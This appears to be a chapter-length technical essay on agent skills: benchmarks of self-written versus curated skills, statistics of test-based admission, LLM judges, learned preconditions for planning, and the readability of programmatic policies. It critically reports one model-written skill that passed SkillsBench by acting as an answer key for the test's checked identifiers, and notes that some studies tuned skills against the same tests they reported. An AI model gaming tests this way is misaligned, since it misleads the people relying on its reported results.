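Language models can now generate skills easily, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these skills are any good. It collects professional tasks, such as analysing flood risk or building a spreadsheet, each with an automatic test of the result. Agents attempted the tasks without skills, with skills that people had selected and checked, and with skills that the agent's own model had written. These skills are mostly prose, so the results apply only indirectly to skill programs.

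The first version, from February 2026, tested seven combinations of model and agent software. Curated skills raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 points, the figure Jiang and colleagues report. Skills written by the models lowered it by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations that could use them. In an updated version with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, curated skills raised the pass rate by almost the same amount, from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the three combinations tested with self-written skills, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill, a larger drop than in the first version.

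In the updated version, one session of the model writes the skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then uses it. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs, most chosen for extreme differences, to find out what went wrong. In ten, the agent never opened the skill. On another task, writing the skill used up the session before the agent produced an answer. Some skills also passed on mistakes. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres, and both agents that used it submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's test changed to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, so the task may have been ambiguous.

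The clearest success was no more encouraging, because the self-written skill would be useless on any other web page. The task was about a page whose layout jumps around, and the skill passed where the curated one failed. But it was an answer key for that page, listing the faulty components and every identifier that the test would check.

Later studies found that models can write good skills if they can test and revise them. The table shows pass rates on SkillsBench. These rates are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different models and versions of the benchmark.

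| Study | No skill | Self-written, not revised | Self-written, revised after tests | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | – | 66.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30.6% | – | 71.1% | – |
| Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 44.8% | 40.2% | 67.8% | – |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had one model session write the skill and another write tests for its output. The revised skills outperformed the human-curated ones within five rounds. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model check which instructions the agent had followed in a failed run, to separate wrong instructions from ignored ones. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let an agent diagnose failures and try up to four new versions of a skill, which a separate reviewer had to approve.

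Human-written skills beat self-written ones in at least one study, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 44.8% of the tasks without skills, 47.5% with skills it had created and 57.6% with human-written skills. Tasks for which Codex had created no skill counted as failures, so the 47.5% is probably too low.

The evidence therefore supports testing skills more than it supports any one method of writing them. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, reports that libraries that properly check a skill before admitting it usually beat those that accept whatever the agent proposes. But the largest gains in the table come from Zhang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, who revised each skill using the benchmark's own pass-or-fail result for a task and then reported the score on that same task. These scores show that an agent can learn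 to repeat a particular task, but not whether the skill helps with similar ones.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose a skill fails with probability p each time it runs, independently of earlier runs. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirty clean tests would be quite likely if p were 1%, but they would happen only 5% of the time if p were 9.5%. Statisticians therefore say that 30 clean tests rule out failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence. The general condition for ruling out a rate p is

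(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and it gives these limits:

| Tests passed, with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Voyager and ASI both admit a skill after one success, which by itself is compatible with almost any failure rate. Even a 1% failure rate matters for skills that run often, because a job that calls such a skill 50 times has only about a 60% chance of finishing without a failure.

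The result of a single run can be misleading. Tan and colleagues took 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its unrevised skills and ran the same skills three more times. On average, GPT-5.5 passed 7 of the 52 tasks per run. SkillRevise, an earlier method for revising skills, had apparently repaired 17 of the failures. When Tan and colleagues reran its skills, only 41% of those repairs held up on average, and GPT-5.5 passed 7.3 of the 52 tasks per run, hardly more than with the unrevised skills. With their own method, SkillPlumber, 86% of the repairs held up.

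Revision also gives an agent more attempts, some of which succeed by luck. SkillPlumber solved 59 of the 87 tasks, compared with 35 for one run of the unrevised skills. Given five more runs, the unrevised skills solved 48 tasks at least once, so 11 tasks is a fairer estimate of what revision added than 24.

These calculations assume that the tests resemble the situations in which the skill will run. Suppose someone tests `fill_tray` 30 times, each time with an empty tray, enough parts in the bin and a `k` between 1 and 6. A perfectly reliable arm passes every test, and would also pass 299 or 3,000 tests of this kind. Then someone calls `fill_tray(2)` when the tray already holds five parts. The first part goes in, but the second `place` fails because the tray is full. The skill doesn't achieve its stated effect, even though the gripper was empty and the bin had enough parts. The 30 tests estimate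 only the probability of failure when the tray starts empty, so they give no information about this case.

Seven tests would have been enough to find the problem, one for each possible number of parts in the tray from zero to six. `fill_tray(2)` fails when the tray starts with five or six parts. When a fixed condition causes a failure, rather than chance, varying the starting state finds it far sooner than repeating the same test. ASI instead re-runs a new skill on the task that produced it, so the test begins in the situation where the same actions have just worked.

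### When the judge is wrong

A test also needs a way to decide whether the run succeeded. WebArena has a program for this, but ASI uses it only to calculate the final scores. While the agent is learning, a language model judges success from the agent's actions, its answer and the final state of the page. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed the tasks, wrote the functions and judged success, so a misunderstanding of the task can pass through all three stages. Their paper gives no error rate for the judge.

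Even a fairly good judge can accept many failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, and its judge accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It accepts 36 good runs and 12 bad ones, so a quarter of the runs the agent learns from are failures. A second judgement after the re-run removes most of these failures if the judge's errors are random, but few if the judge makes the same mistake on a task both times.

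*CoEvoSkills* exposes such errors because it runs the benchmark's hidden test on a skill only after the skill has passed tests written by a model. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep this model independent by running it in a separate session and showing it the task and the output, but not the skill or the reasoning behind it. If the skill then fails the hidden test, the model has to write stricter tests.

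Tan and colleagues ran this system with GPT-5.5 on 117 tasks from three benchmarks, and their figures give a rough estimate of how often the model-written tests were wrong. The system made about 1,360 revisions, and the model-written tests rejected about five in six. About 230 revisions reached the hidden tests and only 33 passed, so roughly six in seven of those the model-written tests let through failed. The error rate is probably lower on ordinary tasks, because these were hard tasks on which the first version of the skill had already failed, and some good skills may have failed the hidden tests by chance.

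Judges can also reject good work. Voyager's judge sometimes did not count spider string as evidence that the agent had defeated a spider. After a false rejection, the agent loses a useful skill or wastes some attempts. A false acceptance adds a faulty skill to the library, where other skills may come to depend on it.

When a skill's effect is stated precisely, a program can often check it without using a model to judge whether the skill succeeded. For `fill_tray(2)`, the program can count the parts in the tray before and after. For a change of address, it can reopen the account page and compare the text with what the user asked for. The check is only as reliable as the camera or web page it reads, but people can test it separately on trays and pages where they already know the answer.

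## Stating the preconditions and effects and planning with them

A program can check a skill's effect, for example by counting parts in a tray, only if someone has stated that effect in a form the program can test. Whoever writes a skill's contract has to choose the predicates, decide how to ground each one, and list those that the skill changes. When several skills' contracts use the same predicates, planning software can combine the skills to reach goals that nobody wrote a program for.

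### Choosing the predicates and grounding them

A contract needs a predicate if the skill can fail when the predicate is false, or if another skill or a user depends on the predicate after the skill runs. The contract for `fill_tray` needs to include the number of parts in the bin, but it can leave out their colour, which makes no difference to the skill.

Code can decide some predicates exactly. On a website, the address of a page and the value in a form field are text, so a program can compare them with the expected text:

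```python
def on_checkout_page(page):
    return page.path == "/checkout"

def quantity_is(page, n):
    return page.field("quantity") == str(n)

def cup_upright(photo):
    return ask_model("Is the cup upright?", photo) == "yes"
```

The third function depends on a vision model's judgement. The model can be wrong if the light is poor or a hand hides the cup, and the question doesn't specify how far an upright cup may lean. If the robot can estimate the cup's angle, its builder could define "upright" as tilted by less than 10 degrees, though the estimate may still be wrong.

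An exact check can also test the wrong thing. `quantity_is` confirms what the form in the browser contains, but not that the shop has saved the order. To confirm that, the program has to read the order confirmation or the shop's database.

The predicates for the tray could have these groundings:

| Predicate | Possible grounding | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty | The fingers can close completely | A very thin part lies between them |
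| At least k parts in the bin | A camera counts them | Some parts cover others |
| n parts in the tray | A switch under each of the six places | Dirt holds a switch down |
| Conveyor clear | A light beam crosses it without interruption | A flat object lies below the beam |

*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) defines a symbol as the name of both a test and the set of states that pass it. For example, the symbol `AtTable13` is true when the robot is close enough to a particular table. A person or a learning algorithm has to set the boundary between "at the table" and "near the table", because a camera image doesn't contain it.

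*A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes two ways to represent such a test. One is a classifier that outputs yes or no for a given state. The other is a probability distribution over the states in which the predicate is true, which a robot can also use to pick a goal state. The review adds that a robot usually learns a skill's conditions more easily with predicates from earlier tasks than with new ones. This is a reason to use the same predicates throughout a skill library.

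### What changes and what stays the same

Planners usually rely on the STRIPS rule that anything a skill's effects don't mention keeps its value. This rule avoids the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes named in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969).

Under this rule, leaving out an effect is the same as denying it. The contract of `fill_tray` promises only that the tray will hold `k` more parts. As a Hoare triple, it leaves open what happens to the bin. But a planner that applies the STRIPS rule assumes that the bin stays as full as before. With five parts in the bin, it would predict that `fill_tray(3)` can run twice. A contract for planning therefore needs another effect:

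```
fill_tray(k)
    requires:  gripper empty; at least k parts in the bin
    changes:   k more parts in the tray; k fewer parts in the bin
    unchanged: everything else
```

The gripper fills and empties `k` times during the run, but the effects describe only the difference between the start and the end, so "gripper empty" belongs under "everything else".

Some predicates follow from others, and a skill's effects should not list them separately. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to put away all the toys on a table before wiping it. Picking up a toy makes "no toys on the table" true only if it was the last one, so this cannot be a fixed effect of the skill. The system lists only that this toy has left the table, and computes "no toys on the table" from the positions of all the toys.

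No similar shortcut exists for preconditions. John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, where the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and researchers call the difficulty of listing them all the qualification problem. A contract can include the conditions likely to vary where the skill runs, and checking the effects can catch some of the other failures.

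### Planning backwards from a goal

Suppose that the goal is "a tray with four parts is on the conveyor", and that the robot has these skills:

| Skill | Requires | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| `put_down()` | Gripper holds something | Gripper empty |
| `refill_bin()` | Gripper empty | 20 parts in the bin |
| `fill_tray(k)` | Gripper empty; at least k parts in the bin | k more parts in the tray; k fewer in the bin |
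| `load_conveyor(m)` | Gripper empty; m parts in the tray; conveyor clear | A tray with m parts on the conveyor; conveyor not clear |

At the start, the gripper holds a brush, the tray is empty, the bin holds one part and the conveyor is clear. A planner can work backwards from the goal, a method known as backward chaining:

1. Only `load_conveyor` can achieve the goal, so `load_conveyor(4)` comes last. The conveyor is already clear, but the skill also needs four parts in the tray and an empty gripper.
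2. Only `fill_tray` adds parts to the tray. The tray is empty, so the planner puts `fill_tray(4)` before the last step. This requires at least four parts in the bin.
3. The bin holds one part, so `refill_bin()` has to come earlier.
4. All three skills need an empty gripper, so `put_down()` comes first. The gripper holds a brush, so this skill can run immediately.

The planner must also check that no step undoes a condition that a later step needs. No step does so here, and the finished plan is `put_down()`, `refill_bin()`, `fill_tray(4)`, `load_conveyor(4)`. The Minecraft agents of Shi, Yuan and Liu also plan by backward chaining.

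The chain records why each skill is in the plan. The robot refills the bin because `fill_tray(4)` needs four parts and the bin has only one. If the bin had held nine, the planner would have left this step out. A person who doubts a step can look up the condition it was meant to satisfy and check whether that condition was false.

But these reasons are only as reliable as the contracts. If someone asks for eight parts in a tray that has only six places, the planner still produces `put_down()`, `refill_bin()`, `fill_tray(8)`, `load_conveyor(8)`. Every listed precondition holds, and the plan looks as sensible as the first one, but the robot gets stuck with the seventh part in its gripper. With complete preconditions, the planner would have found no plan, because these skills cannot achieve the goal.

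A simulation can expose such a plan before the robot moves. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, a planner proposes a sequence of skills. For each step, another component chooses an exact target state that satisfies the skill's effects, and the system simulates the result using a known model of the world. In one example, the plan to press two buttons directly fails, so the planner proposes using a stick. The first attempt with the stick causes a collision, and the next one works. This would help with the tray only if the simulation included the limit of six parts.

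### Which symbols planning needs

The builder of a learned skill may not know its preconditions, or even which predicates would describe them. Konidaris and colleagues show that the skills determine which predicates a planner needs. In their example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock. It has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it. Four predicates are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. The same four are enough for a small grid, a large grid and a real robot with cameras and motors, because the skills handle the additional detail.

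To see why, let Z₀ be the set of states in which the robot might start. Let Iᵢ be the states in which the plan's i-th skill can run, and Zᵢ the states in which the robot might be after the first i skills. A plan of n skills is certain to run if

Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ

where ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely within the second. To check this, a planner has to be able to describe the states in which each skill can run and work out the states in which it can end. Without a symbol for I₁, for example, it can't tell whether even a plan with one step will run.

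The predicates needed for planning therefore depend on the robot's skills, and a robot that gains a new skill may need new ones. With symbols derived this way, an ordinary planner solved a simulated playroom task in a few milliseconds, although the simulation described each state with 33 numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, Konidaris and colleagues replace the sets with probability distributions, so the planner can estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. They also had a real robot learn symbols from its own sensor data. One symbol indicated that a cupboard door was open, which had to be true before the robot could reach for a bottle inside.

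These learned symbols are classifiers or distributions and have no names, so a person has to look at the states in which a symbol is true to know what it means.

### Learning the conditions of a black-box skill

A skill is a black box if its users can run it and see whether it succeeded but cannot read how it works. Records of successful runs are not enough to learn such a skill's preconditions. Ajith and Chamzas (2026) point out in *STRIPS-WM* that an empty list of preconditions is consistent with every success. Their system learns from images taken before and after each action and has no recorded failures, so it provisionally assumes that an action is impossible in any state where the robot never performed it. It allows some exceptions because the robot may not have tried the action there.

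On photographs of a table-setting task, every plan tested reached the goal, compared with 93.5% for a search through the recorded transitions. In a simulated version, plans failed more often on longer tasks, even though the learned effects reproduced every recorded transition exactly.

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, have the robot collect failures deliberately. Their system starts with no predicates and no preconditions, only skills that it can run. It repeats four steps:

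1. A language model proposes sequences of skills. The system favours sequences with a suitable mix of expected successes and failures, and sequences that include pairs of skills it has rarely run one after the other. The robot carries out one of them.
2. The system looks for a successful and a failed run of the same skill that its current predicates cannot tell apart.
3. A vision-language model looks at the images from the two runs and proposes a predicate that separates them. The system keeps the predicate only if it helps to explain all the runs so far.
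4. The system groups the successful runs of each skill by what changed. The predicates that were true at the start of every run in a group become preconditions, and the changes become effects.

The system invents a predicate in two situations. In the first, both runs satisfy the learned preconditions but one fails. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the robot can pick up the item at the top of a stack but not one lower down. SkillWrapper invented a predicate called `top_surface_clear` to represent whether the item has nothing resting on it. The same comparison could expose the fault in `fill_tray` only if one of the runs began with a nearly full tray.

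The second situation occurs when a success and a failure appear to change the same things. Before the system has a predicate for peanut butter on bread, a successful attempt to spread it looks the same as a failed one. Yang and colleagues found that most predicates came from the first situation. An effect usually matters to a planner only when another skill depends on it, and no other skill depended on the peanut butter being on the bread.

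Step 4 can produce too many preconditions if there are few runs to compare. In one case, SkillWrapper invented an unnecessary predicate for items on a cutting board. This split the runs into such small groups that accidental similarities became preconditions.

### When a learned model is sound and complete

Yang and colleagues define when the learned conditions are correct. For each skill, let I be the states from which it succeeds and Φ the states from which the model predicts success. Let β be the skill's true successful end states and Ξ the states that the model classifies as successful end states. The model is correct if Φ = I and Ξ = β for every skill.

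A model is sound if, in every plan made with it, each skill succeeds and leaves the predicted predicates true. It is complete if it contains a plan whenever some sequence of skills would reach the goal. A missing precondition makes Φ too large, so the model is unsound, as with the eight-part tray. A superfluous precondition makes Φ too small, which can make the model incomplete. If `fill_tray` required an empty tray, the planner could never plan to top up a half-full one.

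A correct model is both sound and complete. The proof of soundness goes through a plan one step at a time. The first skill starts in a state in Φ, which equals I, so it succeeds and produces the predicted state. The next skill then starts in the state the planner expected, and the same argument applies. The proof excludes cases in which the model lists two different effects for the same skill in the same state.

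SkillWrapper guarantees less than correctness. Once it has resolved every conflicting pair of runs, its predictions of success and failure match all the runs recorded so far. For future runs, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the error. In its simplest form, if the system chooses among H possible models and has collected K episodes, the probability that its average error still exceeds ε is at most

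H · e^(−Kε)

With a million possible models, about 340 episodes would be enough to be 95% sure of an error below 5%. But the number of possible models grows extremely fast. For one of the real-robot experiments, which had six predicates, five skills and five objects, the paper's upper limit on H has more than 10⁷⁴ digits, so the formula would require more than 10⁷⁴ episodes. The theorem shows that the error shrinks with more data, but builders can't use it to decide when to stop collecting data. It also assumes that skills always have the same outcome in the same state and that the vision model reads every predicate correctly.

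### Results in simulation and on robots

The best evidence for SkillWrapper is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues tested it in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, using GPT-5 to propose and read predicates. The easy problems needed at most 7 steps and the hard ones at most 15. Some problems were impossible, and the correct response to those was to return no plan.

| Source of the conditions | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
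|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without its rules for choosing sequences | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Predicates invented without comparing runs | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| Randomly chosen practice runs | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| None; a model picks each next skill | 46% | 14% | 20% |

The built-in predicates show how much one missing condition can hurt planning. They describe the simulator's states precisely, and this version received the true state instead of reading it from images. But they include no predicate for whether an item has something on top of it, so the planner often produced plans to take an item from the bottom of a stack. These plans did little harm on easy problems, but the planner also returned plans for more than half of the impossible ones.

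A sound model can be useless if it is far from complete, so recognising impossible problems is not enough by itself. The version that practised at random recognised all of them because it had learned so little that it could plan almost nothing.

A real Franka robot arm practised in three small scenes using SkillWrapper. It then solved 77% of test problems in those scenes, compared with 67% using an expert's conditions, and recognised 67% of the impossible problems, compared with 47%. The robot attempted only five problems of each kind in each of three runs, so these differences are uncertain. On a robot with two Kuka arms, which had to open a jar and spread peanut butter, SkillWrapper overtook all the alternatives within five rounds of practice.

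Yang and colleagues suggest that the expert did worse on the Franka because models interpret predicates better when they have written the definitions themselves. What the definitions describe may also matter. The expert defined a clean plate as one that is "cleaned after wiping", which describes its past, while SkillWrapper's model defined a dirty plate by visible traces of food that look different from the plate's surface. A model can check only the second definition from a photograph, so anyone who writes predicates for a vision model should describe what is visible in the image.

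### One model for the motion and the predicates

SkillWrapper adds predicates to existing skills. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, instead train one network to generate the robot's next movements and predict which predicates will be true during them. They call the result a Predicate-Action Skill. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each predicate at each moment, and the system treats the predicate as true if the number is above 0.5. People supply the training demonstrations, the predicates and the contracts.

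A planner uses these numbers in a loop. It makes a plan, runs the first skill until the predicted predicates match the skill's effects, and then plans again from the new state. In one simulated task, PushBarrier, the robot has to open a door in a barrier before it can push a block through. In a demonstration, the researchers closed the door again while the robot was moving the block. The predicates showed that the plan no longer applied, so the planner inserted another `open_door` and the robot reached the goal. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such a recovery works.

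For the main comparison, the researchers trained a single network on each whole task, without a planner, and compared it with separate networks for movements and predicates, using four combinations of training method and network design. On PushBarrier, the single network had the higher reward in all four, with a perfect 1.00 in the best case, compared with 0.83 for separate networks. It also evaluated the predicates correctly 92–94% of the time, compared with 75–84%.

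The results were mixed on two more realistic simulated tasks, working in a kitchen and preparing coffee. The joint network had the higher reward in only one of the four combinations, 0.96 compared with 0.93. In the other three, the separate networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the joint network 0.89 to 0.93. The joint network was more accurate on predicates in two of the four. Its advantage is that a planner can use it, and Quartey and colleagues did not set out to build the best network for a fixed task. But the results don't show that joint learning generally improves either reward or predicate accuracy.

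The planner also relies on a prediction that the network makes before it receives an image of the movement's result. The next prediction uses a new image, so an error can be corrected soon. But the same network controls the arm and reports whether the movement worked, so one error can affect both. A separate sensor for the most important effects would avoid this.

### What misread predicates cost

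Even an accurate reading of each predicate can leave a planner with a wrong picture of the world. Suppose a skill depends on five predicates and the robot reads each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five readings are correct is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

The robot therefore starts with at least one wrong reading about one time in seven. If it takes five such readings before each of four skills, all twenty are correct 54% of the time.

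Real errors are often not independent. On the Franka robot, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 read predicates correctly 86.7% of the time on average. It made no mistakes on four of the six predicates, but was right only 60% of the time on the other two, "gripper empty" and "holding". Errors on these two caused all the planning failures. Because the two predicates describe nearly the same fact, GPT-5 almost always got both wrong together. It therefore got both right about 60% of the time, rather than the 36% expected if the errors were independent. The errors probably occurred because a sponge was hard to see against the background.

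Readings of the twelve predicates for the Kuka robot were correct 98.5% of the time on average. The least accurate, whether the knife had peanut butter on it, was correct only 88.3% of the time. The error rates imply that all twelve readings were correct at the same time in between 82% and 88% of cases, depending on how much the errors overlapped.

Asking the model again would probably not have helped with the sponge, which blends into the background in every photograph taken from the same position. Moving the camera can help more. In a separate test on the Franka, GPT-5 read all six predicates correctly from one viewpoint, but was right about the gripper only 80% of the time from a more distant one. A sensor in the fingers would not depend on the background.

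Training a classifier for the specific task is another option. Wang and colleagues' UniPred asks a language model which skills should make a predicate true or false, uses the answers to label recorded demonstrations, and trains a classifier on these labels. If the classifier can't fit them, the language model revises its answers. UniPred succeeded two to four times as often as methods that relied only on general-purpose models to propose and read predicates.

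But a trained classifier may be reliable only in the kinds of states it has seen. Ajith and Chamzas trained one for a simulated table-setting robot, and it was right 99.7% of the time in scenes where every object was in one of the known places, even when they shifted the camera and added other disturbances. When the robot dropped an object between two places, the readings became unreliable and the robot could not recover. A builder could add a check that every object is in a known place, and have the robot stop and ask for help when the check fails.

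## Reading a skill to predict what the agent will do

A planner needs only a skill's contract to predict what will be true when the skill ends. A person can also read the body and work out which actions the agent will take on the way. Researchers often give this as a reason for writing skills and policies as code, but few have checked how well people can do it.

### Simulatability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and step through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that the difficulty may depend on the size of the whole model or on the amount of calculation needed for one output. A person may therefore be able to work out an agent's action in a given state without being able to take in its whole policy.

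The difference is clear in a decision tree, which is a set of nested yes-or-no tests with an action at the end of each path. If a tree has 1,023 tests in ten even levels, a person can find the action for one state by answering ten of them, but has to read all 1,023 to know everything the tree might do. Lipton therefore argues that trees, lists of rules and linear formulas are not readable by nature, and that a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

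Lipton describes a separate property, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Testing whether a patient's blood pressure exceeds 150 meets this requirement, but testing whether "feature 12" exceeds 150 does not, even though anyone can carry out the test.

### What the code of `fill_tray` tells a reader

The tray-filling skill is short, and its names refer to ordinary things. A reader who knows a little Python can answer some questions about it from the code and its contracts, but not others:

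| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What does the arm do first in `fill_tray(3)`? | It picks a part from the bin | `pick()` is the first step in the loop |
| How many parts does it move if every step works? | Three | The loop runs `k` times |
| Can the gripper hold two parts at once? | No, if the contracts of `pick` and `place` are true | `place` empties the gripper before the next `pick` |
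| Does the skill check that the bin holds enough parts? | Not before it starts | The requirement is a comment, which Python ignores |
| Will the arm try again if a part slips? | Perhaps | This code has no retry, but `pick` may have one inside |
| Which part does the arm take first? | Unknown | `pick` decides, and its contract allows any part in the bin |

Both kinds of simulation are easy here, but they reveal different things. Someone who works through `fill_tray(2)` with an empty tray will predict every action correctly and notice nothing wrong, because working through the code one state at a time covers only the states the reader thinks of. A reader who takes in the whole program can compare the requirements of `place` with those of `fill_tray` and find the missing condition about space in the tray without thinking of a nearly full one.

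### A claim that researchers rarely tested

Larger programs, especially computer-written ones, may be much harder to read. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) report that nobody had systematically tested whether people or machines could interpret policies written as programs. Researchers usually printed a few programs and asserted that they were readable, as Verma and colleagues did with their driving programs. Bashir and colleagues also point out that a neural network is itself a program in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes. A policy is therefore not necessarily readable just because it is a program.

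They suspect the lack of tests is due to expense, since participants would have to understand both programming and the task. Later papers still make the claim without testing it. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) says only that such policies are "intuitively" more interpretable than neural ones. *DiPRL* (2026), which describes a method for learning if-else programs, acknowledges the need to verify whether the programs improve interpretability but leaves this to future work.

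### Language models as substitute readers

To avoid the cost of human readers, Bashir and colleagues had GPT-4 explain programs and then rebuild them from the explanations. They call the result the LINT score, short for LLM-based interpretability, and calculate it as follows:

1. One instance of the model reads the program and a description of its programming language, and explains in ordinary language what the program does.
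2. Another instance checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first instance has to write a new explanation.
3. A third instance receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and tries five times to write a program that behaves as described.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the best of the five attempts.

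The ban on jargon and line-by-line instructions prevents the first instance from dictating the code. Without the ban, that instance could explain even a neural network by listing its weights, and the rebuilt network would behave identically although nobody had understood it.

Bashir and colleagues first tried the method on ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten correctly. They then tried programs that did the same tasks but came from a contest for deliberately incomprehensible code, and GPT-4 rebuilt none of them.

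The main test used 20 policies that a search algorithm had synthesized for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. The researchers made two harder versions of each policy by adding lines that do not change its behaviour. They then measured how often the original and the rebuilt policy chose the same action in the same state, and how often they got the same result against ten opponents.

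| What they compared with the original policy | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rebuilt from the original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Policy rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Policy rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Another policy, chosen at random from the 20 | 0.733 | 0.615 |

The last row is a baseline for the others. An agreement of 0.732 is only as high as the agreement between the original and another policy from the same set. Much of every match consists of workers collecting resources, so policies with different strategies still choose many of the same actions. When the program contained 23 useless lines, GPT-4's explanation preserved almost nothing that distinguished one policy from another.

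Ten human-written Java policies scored higher, with an action agreement of 0.98 for the originals and 0.85 after the researchers added 71 useless lines. This doesn't show that people write more readable policies, because the synthesized policies use a small language made for the game, and GPT-4 had probably seen far more Java. Bashir and colleagues warn that the score can be too low when a program's language is unfamiliar to the model.

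The score can also be too high. A model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the program, so it can fill gaps that would stop a person. The language models of 2026 are much better at reading code than GPT-4 was, so many of these programs would probably score higher today, even though they are no easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues tested the score only against the amount of obfuscation, not against human readers, and they still regard studies with people as the gold standard.

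One of their examples shows that a reader may need to know more than the code to predict what a policy will do. The original policy trains workers in an inner loop, which gives this instruction the highest priority. The rebuilt policy trains them in the outer loop, so other instructions could apparently spend the player's resources first. But early in the game the player has no barracks, which it needs to train soldiers, and cannot yet afford one. Workers therefore still come first, and the two policies behave alike. Someone who understood the code perfectly but did not know the rules of the game would predict a difference.

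### Running time and size

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two simple measurements instead of human readers. The time a policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of working out one action by hand. The policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it.

They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger neural networks. The policies were decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine several inputs), linear formulas and small neural networks. Most were for simple control problems, such as keeping a pole upright, but some controlled simulated robots or played Atari games.

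Before measuring a policy, Kohler and colleagues rewrote it as a plain sequence of Python operations, a step they call unfolding. Software libraries perform many of a network's calculations at once, so a network with many weights may run almost as fast as one with few, but a person has to do the calculations one by one. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got nearly the same scores whatever their size, which contradicts earlier studies in which people found small trees easier than large ones.

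The policies ranked differently on the two measurements. Decision trees were easier to follow than neural networks when measured by running time, which agrees with earlier user studies. But a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Lipton had already drawn this distinction between running time and size, which differ because a tree uses only some of its tests for each action while a network uses all its weights.

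No class of policy offered the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. A small neural network did best on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and a tree did best on the table-tennis game Pong. On Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 inputs, none of the small policies reached the required score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

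Neither measurement takes meaning into account. Renaming `gripper_empty` to `g` makes the program smaller and no slower, so it counts as slightly more readable, although a person would find it harder to read. Loops are also a problem, as Kohler and colleagues acknowledge. `fill_tray(2)` unfolds into four calls and `fill_tray(6)` into twelve, but a person reads the same two-line loop each time. The measurements are useful for comparing thousands of simple policies, but less informative about a library of skills with named functions and loops.

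### Studies with people

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a system that turns a trained neural network into a Python program of nested tests. In the paper's user study, 19 machine-learning practitioners looked at four kinds of policy for Pong, including one made of long polynomials. They rated each from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which inputs mattered, follow the decision, trust the policy and correct it. They gave INTERPRETER's program the highest ratings.

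These ratings measure participants' impressions of the policies more than their ability to predict what the agent will do. Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they were never asked to predict an action. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict what a model would do, and found that people's ratings of an explanation did not indicate whether it helped them.

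The researchers' work with the programs themselves is more convincing. One of the six tests in the Pong program uses the vertical position of the opponent's paddle, which was almost perfectly correlated with the ball's position during training, so the program played well. But a reader can predict that it will play badly if the opponent stops following the ball. Its performance did drop in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, which prevented the drop and left performance in the normal game unchanged.

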